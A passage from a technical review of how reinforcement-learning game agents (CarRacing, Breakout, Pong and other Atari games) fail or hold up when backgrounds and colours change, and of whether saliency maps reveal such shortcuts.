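Tang and Ha attribute AttentionNeuron's lower score to the time it needs at the start of a run to identify its shuffled inputs. Their reshuffling test makes this unlikely to be the main reason. When they reshuffled the patches every 25 frames, the score fell from 801 to 732. A full run contains about 39 reshuffles, so each lowered the score by less than 2 points on average, and a single identification phase at the start can hardly explain a loss of 100. The explanation fits better for another of their agents, which balances a pole on a cart using five input numbers. Each input there has its own memory, which has to start again after a reshuffle, and reshuffling every 25 steps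 cut the score from 472 to 107. In CarRacing, the loss of location, the switch to grey images and the frame differences are all plausible causes of the lower score.

### A suspected explanation for the robustness

Tang and Ha suspect that AttentionNeuron removes information irrelevant to the task before the selection step chooses its ten cells. In their account, the layer learns to do this from sequences of observations and actions during training, so the selection step works with a filtered code instead of raw colours.

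They offer two pieces of evidence that bear on this idea. The first is a picture of the layer's attention. For each of the 1,024 queries, they marked the patch with the largest share of attention. Many queries had the same top patch, so only 10 to 20 different patches were marked at a time, mostly on the road's boundaries. The picture shows only the largest shares, but the code also includes the values of all the other patches, so many small shares spread over the background can still add up.

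The second comes from the pole-balancing agent, whose score fell only from 472 to 461 when five inputs of pure noise were added to its five real ones. The score of an ordinary network built for ten inputs fell from 593 to 137 when noise replaced five of them. The layer can evidently ignore irrelevant inputs in that task, although five noisy numbers are a much simpler distraction than a picture.

Neither result shows what made the racing agent more robust. Unlike AttentionAgent, AttentionNeuron uses grey images, four frames instead of one, frame differences, the previous action and an averaged code. It also normalises each patch, which reduces differences in brightness and contrast between backgrounds. Tang and Ha did not remove these features one at a time to see which mattered.

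The layer's formula gives the same code for a shuffled image as for an ordinary one, so training on shuffled images can't have taught the agent anything that ordinary images would not. This rules out one possible explanation for the robustness, which is that the agent learned a coherent representation of a "deliberately shuffled visual scene", as Tang and Ha suggest. If ignoring the order of the patches helps, it must be because of what the layer leaves out, such as the patches' locations.

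One could test the suspected explanation directly by keeping the car and road fixed, swapping the background, and measuring how much the code changes. Tang and Ha did something similar for the pole-balancing agent when they tried to reconstruct its five inputs from the code with linear regression. The same method could measure how much of the background remains in the code for CarRacing.

### Pictures that move with the track

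The keys consist mostly of frame differences, so it matters whether the replaced background moves. A picture fixed to the screen would produce differences of zero everywhere except where the road passes over it. Its keys would therefore match those of plain grass, and the layer would give it the same share of attention. The picture could still affect the code through the values, but its keys would be easy to distinguish from those of a moving road edge.

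A picture fixed to the track is a harder test because its lines and colour boundaries slide and turn across the image just as the road's edges do when the agent steers. The previous action therefore doesn't help distinguish the picture from the road. This also differs from the pole-balancing test, where the noise did not respond to the agent's actions.

The game code from the 2020 study, Tang's modified CarRacing, draws the replacement image in the track's coordinates, so the image moves and turns with the track. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* does not specify how the game drew the four background pictures used in 2021. They probably moved with the track too, because the 2020 code would draw a single still picture this way without changes. If so, the agent's scores on KOF and Ukiyoe are more impressive, because it can't have relied on motion alone to find the road.

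The code also suggests that the agent saw only a small, enlarged piece of the background picture at a time. It draws one pixel of the picture per unit of track distance, and the agent's image covers an area about 62 units wide and 43 high above the instrument panel. With the Mount Fuji picture, much of the time this piece could be a uniform stretch of sky or snow, which would suit an agent trained with NetRand because it has met uniform areas in many colours. A scene from a fighting game probably has more fine detail, which could explain why the NetRand combination scored 709 on Mt. Fuji and −51 on KOF. Tang and Ha did not compare uniform and detailed pictures, so this remains a guess.

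They also report no test of AttentionNeuron with random noise, the background on which AttentionAgent scored −58. Because that noise is new in every frame, every background patch would change more than most road edges do. AttentionNeuron makes its keys from frame differences, so its good scores on still pictures are not enough to predict how it would perform with noise.

### Two successors from 2025

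Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, kept the AttentionNeuron design but added a curved function to the keys:

K′ = K² + 2K + Q|1 + K|

Since K² + 2K equals (1 + K)² − 1, K affects the result only through its distance from −1. For example, keys of 0 and −2 both give K′ = Q. Such a function can give the highest score to a patch with a middling key value, which AttentionAgent's linear formula cannot do.

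The new function made training faster. After 800 iterations in CarRacing, the modified agent scored 827 ± 34, compared with 383 ± 184 for the original design. Muzaffar and colleagues put convergence at 700 iterations for the modified agent and 4,000 for the original. Training time fell proportionally less, from 73 days to 25 on their workstation, because each iteration took about twice as long. They name generalization to unfamiliar conditions as one aim of their CarRacing experiment, but they report scores only from the original scenery and no test with replaced backgrounds.

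The other successor is Pinto's agent, which steers by the smaller grass area beside the road. To divide the image into segments, it adjusts the colours with a small learned filter, then reduces each of the three colour channels to "high" or "low", which leaves at most eight colours. Connected pixels of the same colour form a segment. The agent describes each segment by 11 numbers, including its colour, centre, area and proportions, and an attention step picks one segment.

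This agent has 1,406 trainable parameters, 62% fewer than AttentionAgent. It trained in 36.5 hours on an ordinary processor, while the patch design took 97 hours with a graphics card. Pinto tested it on 400 new tracks, but not on replaced backgrounds.

Early in training, the eight-colour image merged the road with the black instrument panel because both are dark. A dark area in a replacement picture could also merge with the road and erase the road's edge. By generation 300 the agent had learned to separate the road from the panel, but nothing in training required it to separate the road from dark scenery.

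The agent settled on the smaller grass area early in its evolution and kept that strategy to the end, even as its way of dividing the image continued to change. Pinto explains that the controller adapts to whatever the attention step selects, so switching to another kind of segment disrupts the driving at first. Evolution can therefore get stuck with the first feature that works, even when that feature is part of the background.

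## Breakout and other video games with altered screens

Unlike AttentionAgent and its successors, most game-playing agents use a convolutional network, made of learned filters, and base each action on everything the filters produce. These agents can also fail when the background changes. Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent scored 302 points on the normal screen and 3 after they drew one brick-sized rectangle on the background.

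### Four drawings on the Breakout screen

The agent trained for 43 million frames with A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), a reinforcement learning method in which many copies of the agent play at once and update the same weights. Gamrian and Goldberg then altered the screen in four ways and tested the agent without further training. The ball, paddle and bricks behaved as before. The agent scored 3 with the rectangle, 0 with a square that moved between three fixed places every 1,000 steps, 2 with a set of green lines, and 0 with a set of diagonals on the left side.

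Breakout's plain screen may explain why such small visual changes harmed the agent's play so much. Between the bricks and the paddle, everything is black except the ball, so a network can locate the ball there by responding to anything bright, without being penalised for it during training. Similarly, a constant background left a harmful weight uncorrected in the three-term controller. Gamrian and Goldberg did not test what the network mistook the shapes for, so this is only a plausible explanation.

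The usual way to adapt a trained network is fine-tuning, which means continuing its training under the new conditions. Gamrian and Goldberg tried several versions, keeping some layers fixed, retraining others and restarting others from random weights. Each run lasted 60 million frames. Fine-tuning took as long as training a new agent from scratch, or longer. With the rectangle, new agents reliably passed 300 points, while fine-tuned ones struggled to pass 200 in the same time.

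Gamrian and Goldberg attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the network had learned incidental details of its training images. Lack of exploration may also have contributed. A trained policy assigns high probability to certain actions, so it may keep repeating them after they stop working, whereas a new network starts by trying all of them. Fine-tuning also changes the weights that encode good play along with those that process the background, and an agent scoring close to zero gets little feedback about which weights to change.

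### Translating the altered screen back

Gamrian and Goldberg's fix was to train a second network to turn each altered frame into an ordinary Breakout frame, which they then gave to the unchanged original policy.

The translator is a GAN (generative adversarial network), which trains a generator and a discriminator against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

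To collect training images, an untrained agent played both the original and the altered game. The frames were unpaired, so no altered frame came with the ordinary frame that it should become. Without pairs, a generator could fool the discriminator with any convincing Breakout picture, even one with the ball in the wrong place. The method therefore trains two generators, G₁ from altered to ordinary frames and G₂ in the opposite direction, and requires that

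G₂(G₁(t)) ≈ t

for every altered frame t, and likewise for ordinary frames translated the other way. If G₁ moved the ball, G₂ would have no way of knowing where to put it back, so the round trip would end in a different frame.

GAN training is unstable, and its error measures do not reliably show when to stop. Gamrian and Goldberg therefore tested the original policy with translators from different stages of training and kept the translator that gave the highest game score.

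| Change to the screen | Score without translation | Score with translation |
|---|---|---|
| Brick-sized rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 |

The policy had the same weights in both columns, so its skill at Breakout had survived. It failed because of how the network processed the altered image, and correcting the image was enough to fix the failure. The translator learned to make this correction from about 100,000 frames of each altered game, while the agent needed 43 million frames to learn Breakout.

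The table gives the result of a single test game, so 362 against 302 does not mean that translation improved the agent. The translator was chosen by its game score, so the complete system was not strictly zero-shot, even though the policy was. Each new decoration also needs its own translator.

The translator also mistakenly added and removed bricks, smudged others and sometimes left out the ball. The green lines were especially difficult because they hid parts of the ball in some frames. The policy still scored at least 300, although a single extra rectangle had been enough to make it fail. One likely reason is that walls with missing bricks are common in ordinary play, so the policy had trained on many of them. It also has an LSTM memory, which could help when the ball is missing for a frame or two.

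A related experiment in CarRacing supports the distinction between processing the image and choosing the action. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes agents divided into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a controller, which turns that list into an action. Different agents trained with different background colours. The encoders represented each image by its similarity to a set of reference images, which made their outputs compatible. A controller trained with one background colour could then drive on another with little or no loss in performance, but only when connected to an encoder trained on that colour.

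### Later levels of Road Fighter

Gamrian and Goldberg also tested agents on Road Fighter, a Nintendo racing game whose four levels have the same rules but different scenery. An agent trained on level 1 with A2C, a synchronous version of A3C, scored over 10,000 points on that level after more than 100 million frames. It scored 0 on each of the other three levels. These levels also differ in road width and shape, so the test changes more than the background.

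With translated frames, the agent scored 5,350 on each of levels 2 and 3, and 2,050 on level 4. It drove fast, stayed on the road and recovered from collisions, as it had learned to do on level 1, but it was poor at avoiding other cars. The translator sometimes left cars out, and the agent crashed into them. It also painted bonus cars red, like ordinary traffic, so the agent steered around them and missed the 1,000 points for touching each one. The agent failed mostly where the translator lost information the agent needed, though level 4 also had sharp bends that the agent had not learned to handle on level 1.

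To improve on these scores, the researchers used the translated agent as an imperfect teacher. They recorded five of its games on each new level and discarded any with low scores. A new network, starting from random weights, learned to imitate the recorded actions from the level's own frames, so it needed no translator, and then continued with reinforcement learning. It passed 10,000 points on every level. This took 38.6 million frames on level 2, instead of 159 million for training from scratch, and 13.4 million on level 4, instead of 111 million.

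### Atari games in front of driving videos

*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* tested an agent on an altered background it had not seen in training. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) instead studied agents that had a distracting background throughout training. Zhang and colleagues selected 16 Atari games, mostly with black backgrounds, and replaced every pure black pixel with the corresponding pixel of a video. The videos showed cars driving and came from Kinetics, a large collection of clips. Each new game frame used the next frame of the video, so the scenery moved naturally.

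The researchers trained agents with four algorithms: PPO, A2C, ACKTR (a variant of A2C that makes more careful weight updates) and DQN (Deep Q-Network, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring). The agents received greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, four at a time. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with the normal black background. In four games, they also tried random noise that changed from frame to frame.

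Zhang and colleagues present the scores as learning curves, without a table of final values. In all four of these games, agents learned best with the black background, less well with noise, and worst with video. In Amidar, a maze game, PPO and ACKTR did almost as well with noise as with black, but their scores collapsed with video. In Beamrider, a space shooter, no algorithm learned a good policy with noise or video. Across the full set of games, video made the agents fail completely in some and barely lowered their scores in others. The researchers suspect that a policy can score well in those other games without much attention to the screen, and they tested this more directly with simulated bodies in front of video.

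The network's structure may explain why video was harder than noise. Each filter in the first layer covers 8 by 8 pixels. If it averages 64 independent noise values, the random variation shrinks by a factor of √64 = 8, and a solid game object stands out more clearly. Averaging reduces the variation in a video much less, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. A car in the video is also a compact shape that moves smoothly, much like an object in the game. AttentionAgent lacked the advantage of averaging out noise because it ranked patches individually.

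Unlike in the Breakout test, the training and test videos in this experiment came from the same set of 840, so the agents never faced an unfamiliar kind of background. The videos also played independently of the game, so they gave no information about the right action. Low scores therefore show that the algorithms had trouble learning amid distraction, not that they had learned a shortcut. An agent that does well in this test could still fail with a new kind of video.

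### HackAtari and changes of colour

Researchers can't easily edit Atari games, because the source code is not public. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) works around this by overwriting values in a game's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, for example, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to zero turns every car black. The first version offered 50 such variations across 16 games, with changes to the colours, rules, difficulty or rewards.

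Making the cars in Freeway black changes how they look but not how they drive. Agents trained with PPO on the original game scored 31.4 on it and 24.6 with black cars. PPO agents trained with black cars from the start scored 32.7, so the black cars were visible enough to play well, and the drop came from what the first agents had learned.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended HackAtari to more than 224 variations in 33 games and compared many more agents. The table shows five of the purely visual changes, with the original score before each arrow and the zero-shot score after it. IMPALA is a reinforcement learning method that gathers experience from many games played in parallel. The last row gives the scores from pressing buttons at random.

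| Player | Breakout, red paddle and ball | Breakout, red bricks | Boxing, red player | Freeway, black cars | River Raid, new colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 → 4 | 123 → 144 | 92 → −2 | 27 → 10 | 14,030 → 439 |
| PPO | 391 → 4 | 391 → 413 | 99 → −1 | 31 → 25 | 16,186 → 368 |
| IMPALA | 303 → 76 | 303 → 247 | 94 → −3 | 33 → 28 | 17,421 → 721 |
| Random | 1.3 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 0.9 | 1.5 → 1.1 | 0 → 0 | 1,534 → 1,476 |

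The size of the altered area does not predict the damage. Painting the whole wall of bricks red made little difference to PPO, but painting the small paddle and ball red reduced its score by 99%. An agent has to find the ball and the paddle to play Breakout well. If it finds them by their usual brightness, a new colour can hide them, while the colour of the wall matters much less. Unlike Gamrian and Goldberg's drawings, these recolourings change the foreground. The player still has to hit the red ball, and only its colour is irrelevant to the right action.

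The PPO agent receives greyscale images, so a change in colour reaches it only as a change in brightness. A ball that people see clearly could be faint in greyscale, which might explain part of the drop. IMPALA's 76 points suggest that the red ball is still detectable. Retraining an agent on the red ball, like the earlier retraining on black cars, would show how well it can play with that ball.

In River Raid, where the player flies a jet up a river, agents playing the recoloured version did worse than random play. Random play scored almost the same in both versions, as expected if the recolouring changed only the picture. The agents may have repeatedly steered into the same bank.

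IMPALA kept more of its score than the other agents in Breakout but failed just as badly in Boxing. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its architecture or its training procedure helps it generalise. Their experiments do not separate the two, and the paper describes PPO's network inconsistently, as the standard small network in the main text and as an IMPALA-style one in the appendix.

Removing the mountains from StarGunner, a space shooter, is closer to replacing the background. Random play scored 675 with the mountains and 656 without them, so they seem to be mostly scenery. IMPALA was unaffected and DQN lost 14% of its score. The score of i-DQN, a recent extension of DQN, fell from 55,411 to 9,726. PPO's fell from 29,288 to 15,781, but its scores varied so much between games that the size of this drop is uncertain.

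### Changes to the rules

Other variations change how the game works, and low scores on these can reveal that an agent relies on spurious correlations in the foreground. In the original Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. PPO's score in the 2025 study fell from 18 to −15 on this version, where the lowest possible score is −21. The agent had relied on the opponent's position, which changing the background would not have revealed. Heat maps do not reveal this reliance either, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

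In Kangaroo, the player climbs to rescue a young kangaroo while monkeys attack. Without monkeys or falling coconuts, PPO's score dropped from 13,525 points to 0. In the 2024 study, PPO agents trained on the safe version also scored 0, so the drop is not clear evidence of a failure to adapt to an easier game. The same happened in Donkey Kong without barrels. Agents earn points in Kangaroo by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys takes away easily found rewards and leaves a long climb without any. This makes the game harder for a reinforcement learning agent that has to discover the goal through rewards, although it is easier for a person who already knows the goal.

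In Pong, by contrast, PPO agents trained with the lazy enemy scored 18.1, while those trained on the original game scored −12.6 against the same enemy. Agents could therefore learn the altered game, and those trained on the original failed because of what they had learned there.

Such checks have become faster to run. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, with editable rules, colours and background elements. An agent can train from images for 100 million steps in under an hour. The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them on modified versions without further training. The agents' performance still mostly fell and rarely improved.

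### How people coped with the same changes

Blüml and colleagues also tested people. Their analysis includes 128 participants, each assigned to one of 15 games. Each practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and one modified version for 15 minutes. Average scores were higher on the modified version in 13 of the games. They fell slightly in BankHeist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

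Many of the largest human gains came from easier rules. The average human score rose from 460 to 2,431 in Kangaroo without enemies, and from 17.7 to 35.8 in Freeway with all cars stopped. These gains show that people can take advantage of an easier game, but they are little evidence of how well people tolerate new colours.

Human scores stayed about the same under the purely visual changes. With the red paddle and ball in Breakout, the average went from 8.4 to 10.3, well within the uncertainty for such a small group. The result with the red player in Boxing is even less informative, because participants averaged −2.8 in the original game, which is below random play, and so had hardly any skill to lose. PPO fell from 99 to −1, roughly the participants' score in the original game.

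Everyone played the modified version last, so practice could have raised the scores and tiredness could have lowered them. Participants may also have known about the changes in advance, since the sample instruction page for Freeway states that all the cars are stopped, while the agents had no such warning. The earlier HackAtari study found a similar pattern with black cars in Freeway, where the human average rose from 21.7 to 29.3, but it used as few as three people per game.

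In the original Breakout, people scored far lower than most of the agents. Even with the red ball, IMPALA scored 76 points, several times the human average. The study supports the conclusion that most agents lost nearly all their skill when the colours changed, while people kept their modest skill. This is narrower than the claim in its title.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If an agent fails because of irrelevant pixels, an obvious fix is to remove them. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents that receive only the game's objects. One kind uses object masks, which black out everything except the objects. Another uses binary masks, which also remove the objects' colours, leaving plain shapes. Both kinds were trained with PPO.

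| Test | PPO, full image | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 |
| Boxing, red player | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31 → 25 | 33 → 23 | 33 → 33 |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| Boxing, players swap places | 99 → 57 | 94 → −53 | 96 → −65 |

Even with the background removed by object masks, the agent lost more than half its Breakout score when the ball and paddle changed colour. With binary masks, colour had almost no effect because the policy never received it. The masked agents had lower baseline scores in Breakout and River Raid, but they had trained for only 40 million frames, compared with 200 million for the full-image agent.

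When the two boxers swapped starting positions (last row of the table), both masked agents did much worse than the agent with the full image. They had information about which shapes were on the screen but apparently depended on where those shapes usually appeared. Object-based agents also lost much of their score under many of the rule changes. SCoBots, which make decisions from readable descriptions of objects, were the most robust overall and lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games.

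Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the dependence on position by giving their agent, ORBiT, the position of every object relative to the player. In Asterix, for example, if the player is in row 1, column 0 and a cauldron is in row 1, column 5, the cauldron's relative position is (0, 5). It is also (0, 5) if the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9), so the agent can use the same response in both places without learning it twice.

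After training on 13 Atari games, ORBiT, which uses relative coordinates, lost 4% of its score when tested zero-shot on HackAtari's variations. The same network with ordinary screen coordinates lost 30%. Relative coordinates also raised the score in the original games from 0.54 to 1.10, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference score. A standard agent that learned from pixels scored 0.69, so a list of objects with ordinary coordinates was worse than the raw image.

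ORBiT receives object positions from software that reads the game's memory, so its input would not include a rectangle painted on the Breakout background. In a game without accessible memory, or on a real street, another network would have to detect the objects in the image, and that network could itself depend on the background.

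## Planted hint pixels in Atari: whether heat maps reveal a shortcut

Replacing part of a screen can show that an agent depends on it, but someone first has to guess which part to replace, and a saliency map could help. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps can expose a shortcut by adding a few pixels at the top of the screen that indicated the correct move. Agents that used these pixels looked no different in play from agents that couldn't use them, but their saliency maps were clearly different.

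### Agents that learned from hints

In each of three Atari games, a strong agent served as the expert. On every frame, the researchers encoded the expert's most probable action in "hint pixels", with one position for each possible action and only the expert's choice lit up. New agents then learned to predict the expert's action. A control group trained the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so these agents had to learn from the game itself. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when every agent scored at or above the human baseline.

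The hint pixels are an extreme case of a correlated background, since they match the training target on every frame.

Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of one Breakout agent from each group and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. After watching ordinary videos, 11 students correctly chose the control agent and 15 chose the agent with hints. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the agent with hints. The maps helped, but 13 students still chose wrongly or could not tell.

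The control group makes this a stronger test than a single map. Its agents had hint pixels in the same place, so bright dots attracting saliency can't alone explain the difference between the maps. But researchers who examine an ordinary agent have no such control group and don't know where a shortcut might be. Greydanus and colleagues also don't report scrambling the hints during play for the agents that had learned from them, which would have measured how much those agents relied on the hints.

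### How a blur map is made

The maps in this experiment are perturbation maps, made by changing a small region of the image and measuring how much the agent's output changes. Covering a region with a grey square would introduce new edges and a new colour, so Greydanus and colleagues blurred it instead. The blur is strongest at a chosen point (i, j) and fades with distance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The saliency of the point is

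S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original frame, I′ is the blurred one, and π is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible actions before converting them to probabilities. If a blur changes three action scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.5, 1.2 and 0.1, the saliency is ½(0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.15. The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 points in an 80-by-80 image, and enlarged the result to cover the whole screen.

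A blur map can miss dependence on a plain background, because blurring an evenly coloured area leaves it unchanged. In the three-term controller, the trained weight on the background was 0.2, which was enough to spoil the steering after a repaint. Blurring that uniform background would leave its brightness g at 1, so the map would show zero saliency there. A gradient map, which calculates how fast the output changes with each pixel's value, would show the effect of the 0.2 weight. Greydanus and colleagues preferred blurring because gradient maps are often hard to interpret and measure the effect of small changes that may not correspond to any realistic image.

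The formula also adds changes in all the action scores, even when the decision stays the same. If a blur raises every score by 1, the action probabilities do not change, but with three actions the saliency is 1.5. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found a related weakness by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, starting from the output layer. A map that explains decisions should change a lot when the output layer is randomized, but the blur map changed relatively little. Measuring only the chosen action's score made the map much more sensitive to the learned weights.

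They also compared five perturbation methods by hiding the whole screen and uncovering it in steps, starting with the pixels each map ranked highest. With a good map, the agent's output for the analysed action should rise quickly. No method did well in every version of this test. Methods that blacked out regions to make their maps did well when the screen was hidden with black, but poorly when it was hidden with random noise. A perturbation map therefore measures sensitivity to one kind of change, which may not be the kind an agent later encounters.

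### Explanations tested in Breakout and Amidar

Researchers often use saliency maps to explain what an agent has learned, not only to identify a region. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers on reinforcement learning. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had additional or more direct experimental evidence.

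Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations based on heat maps, using rebuilt Atari games in which they could move objects and change the score directly. Unlike blurring, this produces complete, sharp frames that follow the game's drawing rules. One explanation was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, the gaps that let the ball get behind the wall of bricks. The map highlighted a tunnel, which seemed to support this, but when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting grew weaker or stronger depending on the direction. The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's location and not just on its presence.

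The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game in which the player has to avoid enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. These changes lowered the agent's reward by differing amounts, typically because it died early, so the agent did depend on the score, as the saliency map had suggested. But the score's saliency followed much the same course under every change, so the map gave little indication of how much harm each one would do.

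Enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice and avoid them. To test this last hypothesis, Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each of the five enemies' saliency with its distance from the player. Only two enemies showed a statistically significant relationship, and these were in opposite directions. One was more salient when it was closer (a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency), the other when it was farther away (0.119).

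They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away at each time step and measured saliency again. If the explanation were right, saliency should have risen as an enemy came closer, but the correlations for the five enemies lay between −0.063 and 0.039, and none differed significantly from zero. Gradient and blur maps gave the same result. The measurements did not support the impression, formed by watching the maps, that nearby enemies stood out.

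The researchers measured changes in saliency, not whether the agent dodged, so this result does not establish that the agent ignores nearby enemies. More generally, Huber and colleagues point out that when an explanation fails in such tests, the map may have misrepresented the agent, or people may have misread an accurate map.

### Looking for an unknown shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a closer parallel to the hint pixels in image classifiers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to X-ray and dog pictures as a shortcut. They trained some models to rely on a shortcut and others not to, then checked whether each model relied on it by adding the shortcut to new pictures and seeing whether the model's prediction changed.

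Four kinds of gradient-based map matched the tag's location with similarity scores of 0.47 to 0.88 when a model relied on the tag and 0.41 to 0.81 when it did not, where 1 is a perfect match. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model used it. The maps also failed to reliably reveal reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it, so they may miss background shortcuts, which often have no sharp outline.

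In a study with 200 participants, people who saw maps made with SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 out of 5 for readiness to use. The median was the same whether or not they had been told about possible shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanation methods and concludes, more optimistically, that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts. Both studies concern explanation methods for trained networks in general, not game-playing agents in particular.

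Even when a heat map highlights sensible objects, it may not reveal how an agent uses them. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, obtained reasonable-looking maps from Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height. When they made that paddle invisible while it continued to play, the agent failed even to catch the ball. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the suspicion that agents use the opponent's paddle in this way. The suspicion came from the surprising difficulty of training against an opponent that followed the ball only part of the time, not from a heat map.

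### Four maps of the same Pong agents

The choice of saliency method can also change how much an agent seems to depend on the background. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) built three versions of Pong and trained 50 agents on each. They used four methods to measure how much saliency fell on the balls, paddles and score displays, and how much fell on everything else.

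Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the network's output and divides it among the previous layer's neurons in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5, so the total stays at 10. The other methods were gradient maps, a version of the blur map, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of 20 slightly noisy copies of the image.

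LRP placed most of the relevance on the objects, while the other three tools each placed more than 60% on the background. All four were applied to the same agents, so the difference came entirely from the tools. Beylier and colleagues take LRP's focus on objects as support for choosing it as their main method. But a map that focuses on objects is not necessarily more accurate, because if an agent relies on the background, an accurate map would highlight it.

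A calculation suggests that the blur map could put saliency on the background even if the agent used only the ball. Suppose the ball is 2 by 2 pixels, and the action scores change in proportion to the strength of the blur on it. A blur centred on empty screen nearby also reaches the ball, and the resulting saliency falls with the distance d from the ball as e^(−d²/25). The total over the surrounding area is 25π, or about 79. The ball's own four pixels contribute about 4 of this, so roughly 95% of the saliency would fall on the background.

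This does not explain the gradient maps, which involve no blurring. At an empty pixel, the gradient measures how the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. High values there could mean that the agent would react to something new on the background, as the Breakout agent did to a painted rectangle. Beylier and colleagues did not test this in their Pong games.

Consistent maps are not necessarily accurate either. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained five PPO agents on each of six Atari games, changing only the random starting conditions. The agents' blur maps had an average correlation of 0.924 with each other. Their correlation with predictions of where expert human players would look was 0.320 after training, but it was already 0.170 for networks with random weights. Some of the resemblance to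 human attention therefore comes from the network's structure and the contrast in the image, not from learning the game.

### Selection built into the agent

AttentionAgent steers in CarRacing using the positions of ten patches. It avoids some of these problems because researchers can see which positions reach its controller without having to choose between blurring and gradients.

The unselected patches still matter because all 529 patches vote on which ten to select. At least 519 of the votes come from patches that a picture of the selection does not highlight. Suppose 100 background patches each give 0.020 of a vote to patch A and 0.019 to patch B. A then leads 2.0 to 1.9. If repainting the background lowers A's share to 0.018 per patch, B leads 1.9 to 1.8, although neither A nor B has changed. If only one of them can be selected, the controller now receives B's position instead of A's.

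Pinto describes a helpful form of this influence in his own CarRacing agent, which passes the position of one grass area to its controller. The red markings at the bends can vote for the grass next to them, which reinforces the choice of the correct side, even though the controller never receives the markings' position. Repainting the markings might therefore affect the steering, but a picture of the selected area alone would not show this.

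### From a map to a replacement test

Beylier and colleagues followed up one of their maps with a replacement test in Breakout. DQN and its variant QR-DQN ended training with about 60% of their measured attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C. DQN and QR-DQN strongly favoured the bricks under all four mapping methods. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their score at some stages of training, while PPO and A2C were barely affected. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covered a similar number of pixels but received little attention. No agent's performance changed measurably.

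The result may depend on the colour and the particular agent. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, red bricks did not lower a DQN agent's score, perhaps because red changed the bricks' greyscale brightness less. The two groups also trained their agents separately, and Beylier and colleagues found that DQN's reliance on the bricks varied with the number of past experiences it stored for reuse in training. DQN agents that stored few experiences attended less to the bricks and handled the new colours better.

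A map can therefore suggest which region to replace, but the replacement tests whether the agent relies on it. The test should include several new appearances for the highlighted region and, as a control, a change of similar size elsewhere. Areas with low saliency need testing too, since a blur map can miss a plain background. In the racing game Enduro, Greydanus and colleagues' map highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car, and they presumed that the agent was using the mountains to navigate. Repainting or removing the mountains while leaving the road and cars unchanged would test that presumption.

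## Sonic and a bookshelf robot: backgrounds that predict the right action

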